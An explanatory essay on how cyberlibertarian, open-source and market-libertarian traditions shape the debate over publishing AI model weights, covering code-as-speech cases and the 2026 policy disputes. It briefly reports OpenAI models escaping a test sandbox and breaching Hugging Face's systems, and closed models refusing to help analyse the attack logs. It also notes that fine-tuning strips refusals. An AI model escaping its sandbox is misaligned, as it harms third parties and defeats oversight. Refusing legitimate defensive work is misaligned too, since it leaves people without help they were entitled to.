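# Libertarian traditions in tech culture and the debate over releasing AI model weights

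## What open weights are and what the argument is about

A trained large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers, so the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the comparatively short program that runs them has a working copy of the model.

Many of the best-known AI products are closed models. The developer keeps the weights private, and users reach the model only through the developer's service, by typing into a website or sending requests to its computers. Anthropic's Claude works this way, as do most of OpenAI's GPT models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code behind it. Meta's Llama was an early and prominent example.

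Whether developers should stay free to publish such files is now a major dispute in AI policy. Much of the case for leaving them free comes from three traditions in tech culture that long predate large language models. Some critics think the debate should not start from these traditions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want release decisions to rest on demonstrated safety "rather than ideology or commercial pressure". The wording implies that many people now base their position on ideology or commercial interest and consider the risk only afterwards, a claim that evidence could support or undermine.

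### What a downloaded copy allows

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by twenty-five researchers, gives the clearest account of the practical difference. Someone who holds the weights can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples until its behavior shifts. They can also store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, or remove parts of the model. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but customers can use only the methods the developer offers, usually at a higher cost.

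The holder can also run the model on private hardware, so a hospital or a bank can use it on confidential records without sending them to another company. This means the developer cannot see how people use the model or watch for abuse unless a hosting company cooperates.

These freedoms extend to the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and further training can remove the refusals. Özcan and colleagues describe this as cheap and easy, and add that users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a customer who is allowed to fine-tune a closed model can attack its refusals in a similar way. However, the developer of a closed model can cut that customer off.

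An incident in July 2026 showed why a defender might want a model that no supplier can restrict. OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The company instead used open models that it could run itself.

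People who download a model's weights are not equally able to use them. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more and will not run on an ordinary laptop, so most people who want to use one must rent computers or go through a hosting company. Even developers run short of computing power. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand had exceeded its capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that this shortage is why publishing the weights made business sense, since other companies could then run K3 on their own machines.

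### Why publication is final

A developer who keeps a model closed can respond to misuse by suspending an account, tightening a filter or withdrawing the model, but one who has published the weights can do very little. Hosting sites may agree to remove the file, which slows new downloads, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. Meta faced this problem in March 2023, when its limits on who could obtain the first LLaMA model failed. License terms are a weak substitute for control. Meta's later licenses prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users ignored the prohibition.

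Both sides accept that developers lose control of model weights once they release them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open models, acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, makes the same observation but draws a more cautious conclusion.

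The permanence of a release can also help researchers. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and a scientist who ran an experiment on one of them can no longer repeat it. A published model stays available as long as someone keeps a copy. But a developer who wrongly publishes weights cannot take them back, while one who wrongly withholds them can still publish them later, although the good they would have done in the meantime is lost. This is why so much of the argument is about what should happen before release.

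### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", but most are less open than the label implies. In ordinary software, programmers write source code and a compiler turns it into a working program. Anyone with the source can read it, change it and rebuild the program. A model has no single counterpart to source code. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights. It leaves open whether the training data should count as the source, or whether the weights should because people may prefer to make their changes there. Weights alone do not let anyone rebuild a model from scratch or check what its developer trained it on.

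Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. It requires enough of the code, enough information about the data and enough legal rights for others to study, modify and share the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI along these lines. Few prominent models come close to meeting it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires.

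Developers that publish their models' data and code tend to be research groups. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard guest lecture by a researcher who helped build one such model, lists EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data. License terms also vary. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the MIT license, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million. Lambert thinks such conditions disqualify a license as open source, and courts have barely tested them.

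People blur "open source" and "open weights" in both China and the United States. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) says that "open source", for AI, primarily means open weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, find that the US government uses the term in much the same way. They would stop classing AI systems as open or closed and instead judge eight components of each system separately. Their objection is strong when the concern is transparency, because how well outsiders can inspect a model depends heavily on which parts they can see. For misuse, the weights matter most. Kapoor and colleagues therefore define openness by the weights, since many of the feared harms arise once the developer gives up exclusive control of them, whatever else it withholds.

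### How the dispute developed

The current American policy debate took shape in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration opened a consultation in February 2024 and received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024). In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the order and DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model comparable to a leading closed model from OpenAI. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan that July, and Özcan and colleagues saw growing White House support for American leadership in open weights around that time. On July 17, 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Its debut triggered the industry letter of July 24, according to Axios'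 *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and Moonshot released the full weights on July 27. By September, according to Mozilla's technology chief, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, the strongest was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, and the strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. A rule that bound only American developers would therefore not cover the company with the strongest open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models and Ergo about six. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu are the other main Chinese publishers. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the year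 before July 2026, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

### Three policy questions

The most direct question is whether developers may release weights at all, and on what conditions. The options range from no rule to compulsory testing before release to a ban. A law can also shut out open models without naming them. Nobel and colleagues cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to monitor and control a model after release, which they cannot do for copies they no longer hold.

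A second question is who may have the specialized chips used to train AI models. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of them, and a government can restrict their export or track where they go. Such rules limit who can build a powerful model, whether or not the builder plans to publish it.

Courts decide who is liable after a model has caused harm. Publishing the model's weights complicates that decision because several parties may have contributed to the harm: the original developer, someone who fine-tuned the model, a company that hosted it and the person who used it.

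A person's view on one of these questions does not determine their view on the others. In a statement on July 27, 2026, Anthropic rejected a ban on open weights, called for keeping powerful chips out of China, and asked for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats chips and release as separate issues, arguing that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian state trains in secret and never publishes. Someone else might oppose both export controls and mandatory tests but still want a careless publisher to pay damages.

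### Three traditions

Cyberlibertarianism is the view that digital technology frees individuals and that governments should not control code or networks. Its adherents tend to think people are entitled to publish, copy and run model weights, much as an earlier generation thought about encryption software.

The open-source tradition combines two movements that Lambert distinguishes. The free software movement, organized from 1985, treats users' control of their own computing as an ethical matter. The open source movement, organized from 1998, values openness as the better way to build software. Both hold that users should be able to inspect, change and share the programs they depend on.

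Market libertarianism is the view that property, contract, competition and courts govern technology better than requiring a regulator's approval in advance. Market libertarians warn of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to govern them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, is among those who see this danger in the scrutiny of open-weight models.

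Many people hold several of these views. A start-up founder can consistently dislike state control of code, rely on shared software every day and distrust licensing regimes. The traditions disagree on some points, however. A free-software advocate objects when a company keeps its weights private, whereas a market libertarian does not. Commercial interests also influence positions across all three traditions. Axios notes that a company's business model helps predict its stance, since a chipmaker such as Nvidia gains from every additional model, while a laboratory that sells access to its own model may lose from it.

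### What it would mean to track risk

A person's position on open weights tracks risk if it would change if they changed their mind about how dangerous release is. A position that does not track risk can still be right. Someone who thinks publishing weights is a basic liberty, like publishing a book, has a reason that does not depend on any estimate of harm. But they should not present their position as a finding about safety, and neither should someone who would restrict open models whatever the tests showed.

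If people's views on releasing weights depend on how risky they think release is, those who see more risk should favor more restriction. The relevant estimate is of marginal risk, the harm that release adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other existing tools already allow. A person may think AI is extremely dangerous and also think that publishing weights adds little to the danger. A correlation between perceived risk and support for restriction would be fairly weak evidence that views on release depend on risk estimates, because people attached to open software have a motive to rate its risks low. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether people's risk estimates or their views on restriction came first.

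A more demanding test is whether positions change when the evidence changes, which requires a record over time. Nobel and colleagues supply two cases that show the difficulty. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta championed open-source AI in July 2024, but a year later he wrote that his company would have to be careful about what it released. Sam Altman of OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. In January 2025 he conceded that the company may have been on the wrong side of history, and that August it published an open-weight model. These changes alone do not show that evidence about risk moved either man. Altman made his remark the month DeepSeek released R1, which changed OpenAI's competitive position as well as the state of the technology.

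Positions on releasing weights can be compared by whether their holders name a level of danger that would change their minds. A developer who promises to withhold any model that measurably helps a novice make a pathogen has named such a level, and outsiders can later check whether the developer kept the promise. The main statements of July 2026 are vaguer. Microsoft and its co-signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" but do not say how much harm would justify holding a model back. Anthropic wants tests for "sufficiently capable" models but does not say which results should stop a release.

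## The cyberlibertarian case for treating weights as speech

Cyberlibertarianism's best-known text was a response to a law restricting online speech. On February 8, 1996, President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that, among other things, made some indecent language online a crime. John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, wrote his reply at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In the email that carried it, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (1996), he complained that swearing online could now bring a $250,000 fine.

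In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), Barlow told governments that they had "no moral right to rule us", because just power rests on consent and people online had given none. He also made a practical claim, that governments had no means of enforcement worth fearing. People still make both claims about model weights, arguing that the government has no right to stop publication and could not if it tried. The two claims need separate defenses, because whether a rule can be enforced doesn't settle whether it violates anyone's rights.

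The cypherpunks, programmers and activists who gathered around a mailing list in the San Francisco Bay Area from 1992, set out to make the practical claim true. Eric Hughes, one of the founders, argued in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993) that people could not expect governments or companies to grant them privacy and would have to build it themselves, by writing encryption software and giving it away. Another founder, Timothy May, expected encryption to weaken the state's power to tax and regulate. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, first circulated in 1988, he conceded that many official fears about crime and national secrets were valid, but predicted that the technology would spread anyway.

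At the time, the US government classed encryption software as a munition. It came to count posting a program on the internet as exporting it, because foreigners could download the file. Investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann for publishing PGP, the email-encryption program he wrote, online. Yet the export rules of the late 1990s covered source code on a floppy disk but not the same text on paper. Protesters mocked the policy by wearing T-shirts printed with a working encryption program.

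### What the courts decided about source code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He submitted the source code and papers explaining it to the State Department in June 1992, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Officials replied that he needed a license to publish any of it, including the academic paper. They dropped their claim over the paper after he sued in 1995. His lawyer, Cohn (1996), asked in a motion when the government could ever make a citizen "submit his ideas to a government agency for review and licensing". American law calls such a requirement a prior restraint because it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional.

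Bernstein won in the district court and then, in May 1999, before a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court. Writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) reasoned that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and can use it to express an idea or a method. A computer runs only the compiled version, called object code. Under the licensing scheme, officials could refuse any export that they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They could also refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The majority held that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Internet Library records that Judge Bright, the other judge in the majority, found merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive.

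The opinion, the most famous ruling in the cyberlibertarian canon, stood for less than five months. On September 30, 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, which therefore binds no court. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) recounts that the rehearing never took place. The government loosened its rules, the case went back to the district court, and in October 2002 a government lawyer told the judge that officials would not enforce several of the remaining provisions. The judge dismissed the last claims in 2003. LWN reports that some of them failed for lack of standing, meaning that Bernstein had not shown that the government might use the rules against him. His press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), announced that the case had ended "for now".

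*Junger v. Daley* left a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely but would need a license for an electronic version that contained the restricted software. Writing for the Sixth Circuit, Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects it. Martin added that judges should consider what the code does when they decide how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The court returned the case to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. In a comment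 in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger called his own case, not Bernstein's, the leading authority.

The slogan "Code is speech", which Silicon Valley took from these cases, goes further than the judges did. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2024) interprets the holding narrowly, to mean that something can be speech even if it is code. That leaves open whether a given piece of code counts as speech and how much protection it gets. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against distributing it.

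### From source code to weights

The argument for model weights takes over the structure of the encryption cases:

1. The First Amendment protects the publication of computer code.
2. Model weights are like code in the respects that matter.
3. So the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.
4. A rule that makes people get government permission before they publish protected expression is a prior restraint, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional.
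5. So a licensing requirement for publishing weights is presumptively unconstitutional.

Advocates have made this argument with varying confidence. When the Commerce Department asked for comments in 2024, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned only that courts "may find" a First Amendment problem in export controls on weights, as Rozenshtein reports. At about the same time, the policy writer Dean Ball called the constitutional argument a good one in his Hyperdimensional essay *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, on the grounds that models are "simply the fruits of mathematical knowledge".

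EFF revived the comparison between AI models and encryption in June 2026, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It argued that restrictions on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old ones on encryption, and that freedom of expression requires access to such tools. Mythos and Fable were closed models, so no one was trying to publish their weights.

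The Ethical Spectacle's *Encryption's Bounty*, commenting on Bernstein's 1999 victory, observed that once his lawyers had persuaded the court that source code was speech, the rest of the case followed easily. The argument for weights likewise depends almost entirely on whether they are like code, since few people dispute that requiring a license for speech is suspect.

Weights differ from source code in the respect that persuaded Fletcher. Rozenshtein compares a short program that defines a small model with the numbers that make up the model's weights. Anyone with basic Python can follow the program, but even a skilled engineer can't interpret the numbers without running the model or analyzing it by computer. People write source code partly to explain things to each other, whereas weights mostly control what a machine does. For this reason, *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026)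 concludes that sharing weights is conduct and not speech.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably not weights, which it compares to object code. Rozenshtein, who generally supports open models, agrees on this point, although Mark and Scher favor restrictions on dangerous models and wrote the paper to help lawmakers design rules that courts would uphold.

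The comparison to object code may overstate the case for treating weights as speech, because a compiler produces object code from text that a programmer wrote, whereas no one writes a model's weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) makes this point about copyright and leaves the First Amendment question open, since speech law may require a different degree of human control. The point still weakens the idea that a published weight file contains its publisher's words.

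Defenders could argue that sharing weights communicates knowledge, since researchers learn a great deal from them. Rozenshtein answers with an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who criticized the *Junger* decision on similar grounds. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone one and let them take it apart. If that made the lock speech, everything would be speech, because any object conveys information about itself.

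In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, a blog post named after the article it attacks, Muffett dismissed Rozenshtein's view as "poppycock" and predicted that people would be printing weights on T-shirts by 2026. The joke recalls the encryption protests, but model weights are far larger than encryption code. At four characters a number and 3,000 characters a page, a model with a trillion parameters would fill more than a billion pages, so nobody would publish it in that form to make a point about mathematics.

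### The better reply rests on users

Cyberlibertarians have a stronger argument that does not depend on weights resembling source code. Rozenshtein himself points out that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though nobody reads the game's object code. Players have a right to the experience the code produces. People likewise use language models to write, learn and look for ideas, so a rule that keeps them from using a model may restrict their speech even if the weight file expresses nothing.

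*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) makes a similar argument. It describes whether a company has speech rights in output that no one at the company could predict as a hard question, but suggests that courts may not need to answer it because users have rights of their own. In *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) relies on Supreme Court decisions that protect a right to receive information whatever its source. Barthold adds that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. On that view, there is some human expression behind the weights, in the developer's decisions rather than in the individual numbers.

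Rozenshtein anticipates the appeal to users. He points out that hundreds of millions of people use models through a company's service and don't need the weights, so a government that restricted weights but left the services alone would not cut them off. This answer is good only if access through a company is an adequate substitute for holding a copy, and the older cypherpunk arguments about privacy and independence are reasons to think it is not.

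One argument for open weights is that they make users less dependent on companies. Ball describes a historian who wants a model to analyze archival documents full of racist language but finds that a closed model's filters get in the way. He also cites a custom version of GPT-4 that answered questions about newly released court documents in the Jeffrey Epstein case until OpenAI blocked it without explanation. He thinks the law, rather than a few cautious firms, should set the limits of acceptable use for everyone.

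The state can also apply pressure through a company that offers a model as a service. The export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic complied by shutting both models down for everyone. Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, a post in a gun-rights newsletter, puts the interruption of open access to Fable at twenty days. A reader commented that companies with huge losses and capital needs cannot easily resist a government, and contrasted them with open-weight models that run locally. No official could have switched off a model already on people's own machines. The shutdown is the best recent evidence for the cyberlibertarian position, because users lost access through the kind of dependence that cyberlibertarians warn about.

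The privacy argument is more mixed. When people run a model on their own computer, their questions never reach a company from which the government could demand them. But the surveillance that most worries civil-liberties groups does not depend on those questions. Matthew Guariglia, an EFF analyst, argued in testimony to a House subcommittee (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026) that people once owed much of their privacy to the high cost of following them. A language model could now infer which mosque someone attends from their website visits, social media activity and phone location. Running a private model protects nobody from that, and an agency can download open weights as easily as a citizen can. Guariglia therefore asks for limits on the government, such as judicial oversight of surveillance and a ban on buying data that would otherwise require a warrant.

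The privacy argument is also weaker for the largest open-weight models, which will not run on a personal computer. A licensing rule that covered only the most capable models would leave most home use unaffected. People who run a large open model through a hosting company can choose among hosts, which gives them some freedom from any one company's filters, but they must trust the host with their data.

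### Licensing with safeguards

Even if courts accepted the argument from users' rights, some licensing could survive. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing scheme for speech needs: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. The encryption rules lacked nearly all of these, so *Bernstein* was as much a ruling against unchecked official discretion as one in favor of code.

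The level of scrutiny would depend on the test that a model had to pass. If a rule does not depend on what a model communicates, the government need only show that the rule is substantially connected to an important interest. If a test checks whether the model will give instructions for a biological weapon, a judge might decide that the rule targets content, and the government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet even this standard. They point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

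On October 28, 2026, Lawfare, the national security law site that had published Rozenshtein's article, published Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. The proposal is attractive while no court has ruled on the question. Requiring a regulator to publish its standards and defend its refusals before a judge would make it harder to refuse licenses on poor evidence or out of a grudge, with little burden on a regulator that has good evidence, though court review takes time and might expose sensitive test results.

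The strongest cyberlibertarian reply is that even a fair licensing office can refuse permission to publish. Fletcher warned that this power leads people to censor themselves even if officials never abuse it, and a start-up or a university may drop a release because it cannot afford the process. These harms are real, but they have to be weighed against the harm that a particular release might do, so the argument depends on risk after all, which it was meant to avoid. Much of EFF's complaint in June 2026 was about fairness. EFF objected that the administration had singled out one company, without clear standards, while similar models faced only a voluntary testing scheme. Vagle's safeguards would largely meet that objection. TheZvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, likewise called the White House's earlier limits on Mythos a move towards prior restraint but still thought that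 such a regime could be right if officials implemented it well.

### Whose freedom the tradition serves

Critics of cyberlibertarianism have long argued that it is wrong about who benefits. The British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron published *The Californian Ideology* in 1995, before Barlow wrote his declaration. They described a mix of San Francisco's counterculture and free-market economics, united by faith that technology would liberate everyone. They argued that its believers overlooked the people whom the new economy left behind and the decades of public money, much of it military, that had built computing and the internet. They saw *Wired* as the ideology's house journal, and its founding editor, Louis Rossetto, replied that Europe lagged in technology because its states taxed and regulated too much.

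The political theorist Langdon Winner raised the objection most relevant to weights in *Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community* (1997). He argued that writers in this tradition move from defending the freedom of individuals to defending the freedom of very large companies, as if the two were the same. Bernstein was a student who had written his own program, whereas the strongest open weights now come from companies such as Moonshot, and training them takes resources that no student has. A defender can answer that American law also protects corporate speech, and that the historian with the archive benefits no matter who paid for the training. Both answers are fair, but they turn the case into one about the public's access to a product, and governments routinely regulate products.

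David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture, went furthest. In *Cyberlibertarianism*, published posthumously in 2024, he argued that the language of digital freedom serves corporate power by making democratic regulation look illegitimate, even when people on the left use it. He counted EFF among the organizations that spread it. Guariglia's testimony to Congress partly answers this charge. He said that EFF gets less than five percent of its funding from corporate sponsors and most of it from more than 30,000 dues-paying members. But Golumbia's claim was about effects as well as motives, and an honest, independent group can still help an industry. EFF's conduct is better evidence. It opposes the use of generative AI for mass surveillance, which AI companies could profit from, so its positions do not simply follow the industry's interests. On open weights, however, its positions coincide with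 those of chipmakers and of the companies that publish models, so its record on that issue doesn't show whether it is acting on principle or serving the industry.

Admirers of Barlow complain that critics attack a caricature. Boing Boing (2016) wrote on the declaration's twentieth anniversary that it survived as both an inspiration and a straw man, while Quartz praised and mocked it in the headline *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace*. The complaint has some force, since the lawyers who now defend open weights argue about how government authority online should work, and few of them deny that it exists.

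### Whether any danger would justify restriction

Some people who hold this view say openly that danger would not change their minds. In 1988, May accepted that criminals would benefit from encryption but did not see this as a reason to stop. The newsletter Open Source Defense similarly argues that one can agree AI is dangerous and still deny that it needs regulation. It prefers the Second Amendment to the First as a model because gun-rights supporters already believe that dangerous technology should be widely held and that its good effects will deal with the bad ones. This position does not depend on how large the risk is, but it does rely on the prediction that defenders with the technology will keep up with attackers, which could turn out to be false.

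Lawyers in the tradition accept more government regulation. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* allows that states may act in a few narrow gaps. First Amendment law also lets courts block publication in extreme cases. The test that emerged in 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher discuss one case, from 1979, in which a federal judge found the danger grave enough and blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

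A cyberlibertarian who adopts the Pentagon Papers test accepts that some dangers could justify blocking a release of weights, but the government could seldom prove such a danger before the weights were out. The harm would come later, through the choices of people the publisher has never met, and evaluations can show what a model can do but not who will use it.

EFF's own statements rely more on facts. Guariglia acknowledged that AI has sharply reduced the skill needed to find security flaws in software. He proposed disclosing the flaws, installing fixes promptly and writing critical programs in safer languages. These are serious remedies for software, which people can repair, but they do not apply to a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Two weeks later EFF argued that Mythos did not justify special controls because other models were already closing the gap. This argument depends on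 the level of risk, since it would fail for a model with a large and lasting lead in some dangerous ability. EFF even conceded that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", but it did not say how large a lead, or which ability, would be enough.

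## The open-source case for public scrutiny and modification

The free software movement began with a complaint about companies rather than governments. AT&T, which then owned the Unix operating system, had sharply raised the price of a license. As Ratto (2001) recounts in *Leveraging Software, Advocating Ideology*, the programmer Richard Stallman responded by starting GNU, a free version of Unix. In the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program counts as free if its users have four freedoms, numbered from zero:

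- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on copies of their changed versions.

Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to source code, which the project defines as the form of a program that people prefer for making changes. People may charge for free software, and a license that bars commercial use is not a free license. The project calls a program that denies users these freedoms an "instrument of unjust power", because the developer controls the program and, through it, the user.

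A programmer who gives code away without conditions cannot stop a company from building a closed product out of it. Stallman's remedy was copyleft, in which the author keeps the copyright and licenses the program on the condition that anyone who distributes it, changed or unchanged, gives the next user the same freedoms and the source code. The best-known copyleft license is the GNU General Public License, which covers Linux. Copyleft uses copyright law, which normally restricts copying, to guarantee the right to copy. Because it relies on courts to enforce that law, it fits awkwardly with the view that the state should leave code alone.

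### Raymond's practical case

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond defended the same practices on different grounds. He had assumed that small teams of experts had to build large programs in private and release them only when finished, as if building cathedrals. He changed his mind because of Linux, which Linus Torvalds had started as a student in Helsinki. Torvalds took contributions from anyone and in the early days sometimes released more than one version of the system's core in a day. Raymond then ran his own email software project in this "bazaar" style, and it succeeded.

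His explanation, which he named Linus's Law in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, was that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". With enough testers and fellow developers, someone will soon identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Debugging suits a crowd because debuggers need little coordination with each other, and each uses the program in a slightly different way. They also select themselves, since few people submit a fix unless they care about the software and understand it. Torvalds corrected him, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

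Raymond's main evidence was that Linux worked. He argued that if Linus's Law were false, a system that complex, changed by so many people, should have collapsed. That is suggestive, but Linux attracted an unusual number of skilled readers, and publishing a program's code does not guarantee that anyone will read it. Raymond also mentioned a side benefit that matters a good deal for AI, which is that developers who release often have "less to lose if an occasional botch gets out the door", because a corrected version soon follows.

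In 1998, after Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of its browser, Raymond and Bruce Perens proposed the term "open source". Kelty explains in *Culture's Open Sources* that they wanted to shed some of the "political baggage" of free software and profit from the internet boom. Raymond told the magazine Salon that ideology was "just a handicap" and that the case should rest on economics and development methods. Stallman replied that talking about freedom did make some people uneasy, but that society would be no better off if everyone stopped.

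Raymond and Stallman could agree about almost every program and still disagree about releasing a dangerous model. Raymond defends openness by its results, so evidence that it made some kind of technology worse would count against his case. Such evidence would not settle the question for Stallman, who argues from what developers owe their users.

### A movement without a shared politics

Some leaders of the open-source movement are libertarians. According to Waging Nonviolence's *An anthropologist in the midst of a geek insurgency* (2013), Raymond criticized the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman for saying too little about hackers who oppose copyright as an affront to the free market. Coleman had spent years among open-source programmers, including those who build Debian, a version of Linux, and had formed a different view of them.

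Coleman (2004) reports in *The Political Agnosticism of Free and Open Source Software* that free software developers, when asked, firmly denied that their work had a political aim. They were happy to see a panel on free software at an anti-globalization conference, but they rejected any claim that free software itself opposed globalization. They felt a political label would taint technical decisions and put off contributors. This neutrality helped the software spread. IBM promoted it to business customers for its "market agility", while activists at Indymedia, a network of left-wing news sites, ran almost everything on it and admired it as anti-capitalist.

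Coleman saw political effects in the movement, because its developers' success undercut the assumption that innovation needs strict intellectual property. The developers cared a great deal about their freedom to write and share code, but they had different reasons for taking part. Some thought open development was more efficient or would keep markets open, while others had strong ethical beliefs that they did not want to press on anyone else (Coleman, 2006).

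A later study, *Towards An Empirical Theory of Ideologies in the Open Source Software Movement* (Yue, Wang and Redmiles, 2023), found a similar mixture in interviews with 22 contributors from 14 countries and recorded talks by 41 current and former board members of the Open Source Initiative. The values include autonomy and meritocracy, which a libertarian would recognize, but also altruism and reciprocity. One board member described open source as a free market in ideas and software. An interviewee welcomed it for removing the "extremist political dogma" of free software. Others distrusted the companies that pay contributors or fund projects, because donors gain influence over decisions.

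The researchers emailed 540 contributors and 19 agreed to be interviewed, so the sample was small and largely self-selected. The study did not measure political views, so it cannot show what share of the movement is libertarian. It does show that a long record of open-source work does not reliably predict whether someone would oppose a safety test for AI models.

### The letter of July 2026

The industry letter of July 24, 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, applies this history to AI. Microsoft and its co-signatories begin with the "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. They write that the United States now faces a similar choice. Those pioneers were Stallman's generation, who called their work free software and thought closed programs unjust, but the letter's own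 reasons are closer to Raymond's.

The signatories first argue that access to an advanced model lets a start-up, university or public agency build on it without training one from scratch, and reserve expensive frontier models for the problems that need them. They also expect more competition among model developers and in chips, cloud services and applications, which should lower prices and spread the gains. Third, they argue that a customer with its own copy has more control, because it can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier.

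The signatories' fourth argument is that open weights can make AI safer. They point out that outsiders can break into or misuse closed models, which can also fail in ways that nobody outside the company detects. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and they give defenders tools comparable to the attackers'. The signatories cite open-source software as proof that transparency can be safer than obscurity.

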